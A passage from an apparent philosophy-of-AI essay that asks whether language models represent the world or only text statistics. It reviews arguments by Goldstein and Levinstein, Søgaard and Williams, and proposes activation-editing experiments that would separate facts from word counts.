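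When a model can use tools, its training can depend on a wider range of facts. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe agents built on language models that work with code editors, web browsers and file systems, and try again when a plan fails. If an agent is rewarded in training for deleting a file, the reward depends on whether the file is gone, whatever the agent says about it. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, an agent trained to find the current capital could look it up and answer "Kraków" while "Warsaw" was still the answer in most text. Williams calls systems that act in a web browser an interesting intermediate case between models confined to text and models that control robots. Such agents also meet part of the sceptics' demand for a practice, since they act, discover that they were wrong and correct themselves.

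Tools may make an internal map less necessary. An agent that always looks up capital cities has less need to store them correctly, and training may reward the habit of looking them up. The whole agent's success can therefore depend on the world even if a particular structure inside it matches only word statistics.

### The case that models already represent the world

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models already satisfy the main conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

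- their internal states carry information about the world;
- these states affect what the models do;
- the models reason with them in ways that resemble ordinary human reasoning;
- the relations among the states mirror relations in the world;
- a process of selection, namely training, produced them.

On the last condition, they reject the idea that next-token prediction can select only for knowledge of text. A model that represents some physics can better predict the words of a physics textbook, so training it to predict can favour representing physics. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, and cells that track prey acquired that function because catching prey helps animals do both.

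Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the octopus in much the same way. They argue that scientists infer what microscopic things are like from the patterns those things produce, and that a capable octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages. They cite Shai and colleagues' transformers, which came to encode probabilities for hidden states that never appeared in their input.

This is a strong reply to the claim that learning from text rules out worldly content in principle. It is weaker as evidence about any particular model, because the results come from different systems and few of them distinguish representing the world from representing the text. Othello-GPT provides the clearest evidence that internal states affect behaviour, but in Othello the list of moves completely determines the board, so the facts can't vary independently of the text. Goldstein and Levinstein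 themselves say that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of language.

For colour, they rely partly on Patel and Pavlick's 2022 study of GPT-3, a text-only model. Given examples that paired names for reds with numerical colour codes, the model could then pair names and codes for blues. This suggests it can use the relations among colours to handle new cases. But the names and codes are both text, so patterns in how people use them could also explain the result.

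Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues from structural similarity. Researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary from two separately trained sets of word vectors, without any translated examples, because the two sets have such similar shapes. Simple linear maps can also align word vectors with vectors computed from images. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to each other. He adds that models compute with the relations among their vectors, as in the study that added the same vector to different countries to get their capitals. Several studies have found that models perform better when their structure is closer to that of other languages or of databases of facts.

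Williams's confound also applies to the alignment with images. If the statistics of text match the structure of the visible world, anything that matches those statistics will also align with images. The link with performance has the same weakness, since a model that has learned the statistics better should both perform better and match the world more closely. Søgaard claims empirical support only for "weak referential semantics", in which a model's states refer to some representation of the world, such as image vectors, and not to the world itself.

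Søgaard has a better argument against appealing to human feedback. Suppose a pre-trained model already answers so well that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The models before and after are identical, but only the second has had the training that is supposed to give it content about the world. If someone puts copies of both online, this view implies that some copies represent the world and others, with the same weights, do not. Søgaard finds this absurd. He directs the argument at Patrick Butlin and at Mollo and Millière, but it also applies to Williams.

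A defender of the historical view can accept the conclusion and still hold that identical networks can represent different things. Two identical banknotes can differ in a similar way, since only the one that came from the mint is genuine. But identical networks respond in the same way to every prompt and intervention, so a difference in their histories can't help us predict or edit them. To do that, we need to know whether a structure follows the facts or the word statistics when the two differ.

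### Pulling the facts and the text apart

The model would answer "Warsaw" whether the structure is about the world or about text, so Poland's move would not settle the question by itself. Williams suggests changing the model instead, using cases where the facts and the word counts already disagree. People probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust the geometry of countries and cities in a layer to match the real capitals more closely, and separately to match the word counts more closely. If the model exploits the match with the world, the first adjustment should improve its performance more than the second.

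What counts as help depends on the model's task. For a model that has only been pre-trained, Williams would measure whether its outputs became more probable as text. For one trained on human feedback, he would measure whether more of its answers were true.

Chen and colleagues carried out part of this experiment in a 2023 study that Williams describes. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models, then pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates or towards them. Pushing the activations away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. But both models were only pre-trained, so by Williams's standard Chen and colleagues should have measured how probable the answers were as text, not whether they were true. They also didn't try a rival adjustment based on word counts.

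The sceptic could answer even a complete version of this experiment, because the statistics of text include much more than how often two names occur together. Many texts state that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so a rich enough description of the statistics also identifies the real capital. Whenever the facts match the network's internal structure better than one statistical pattern does, the sceptic can propose a more complicated pattern.

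*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) defines when text carries no information about the difference between two states of the world. The states are linguistically equivalent if the probabilities for the next token are the same in both after every possible passage of text. No amount of training on text could enable a model to distinguish equivalent states. If two states are not equivalent, the difference affects what people write, so a model could in principle learn it.

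A harder test would use one fact in texts that treat it differently. Suppose a researcher finds the structure that seems to store Australia's capital and changes the stored city from Canberra to Perth. In a story, an honest guide should now name Perth, a character who is lying about the capital should avoid Perth, and a quiz host should mark "Canberra" wrong. If the model relied on separate word patterns for guides, liars and quizzes, we would have no reason to expect one edit to change all three. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) proposes a similar criterion: whether a system's operations still track content when content and word statistics diverge. According to the paper, the findings so far are consistent with internal states tuned to the statistics.

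If a model passed, the sceptic's complicated text pattern would have to do everything that a representation of the capital does, and we would then expect the same behaviour whether or not we called it "only text". Someone who thinks meaning requires a practice could still deny that the structure is about Australia, but no experiment on the model's activations would be evidence for or against that objection.
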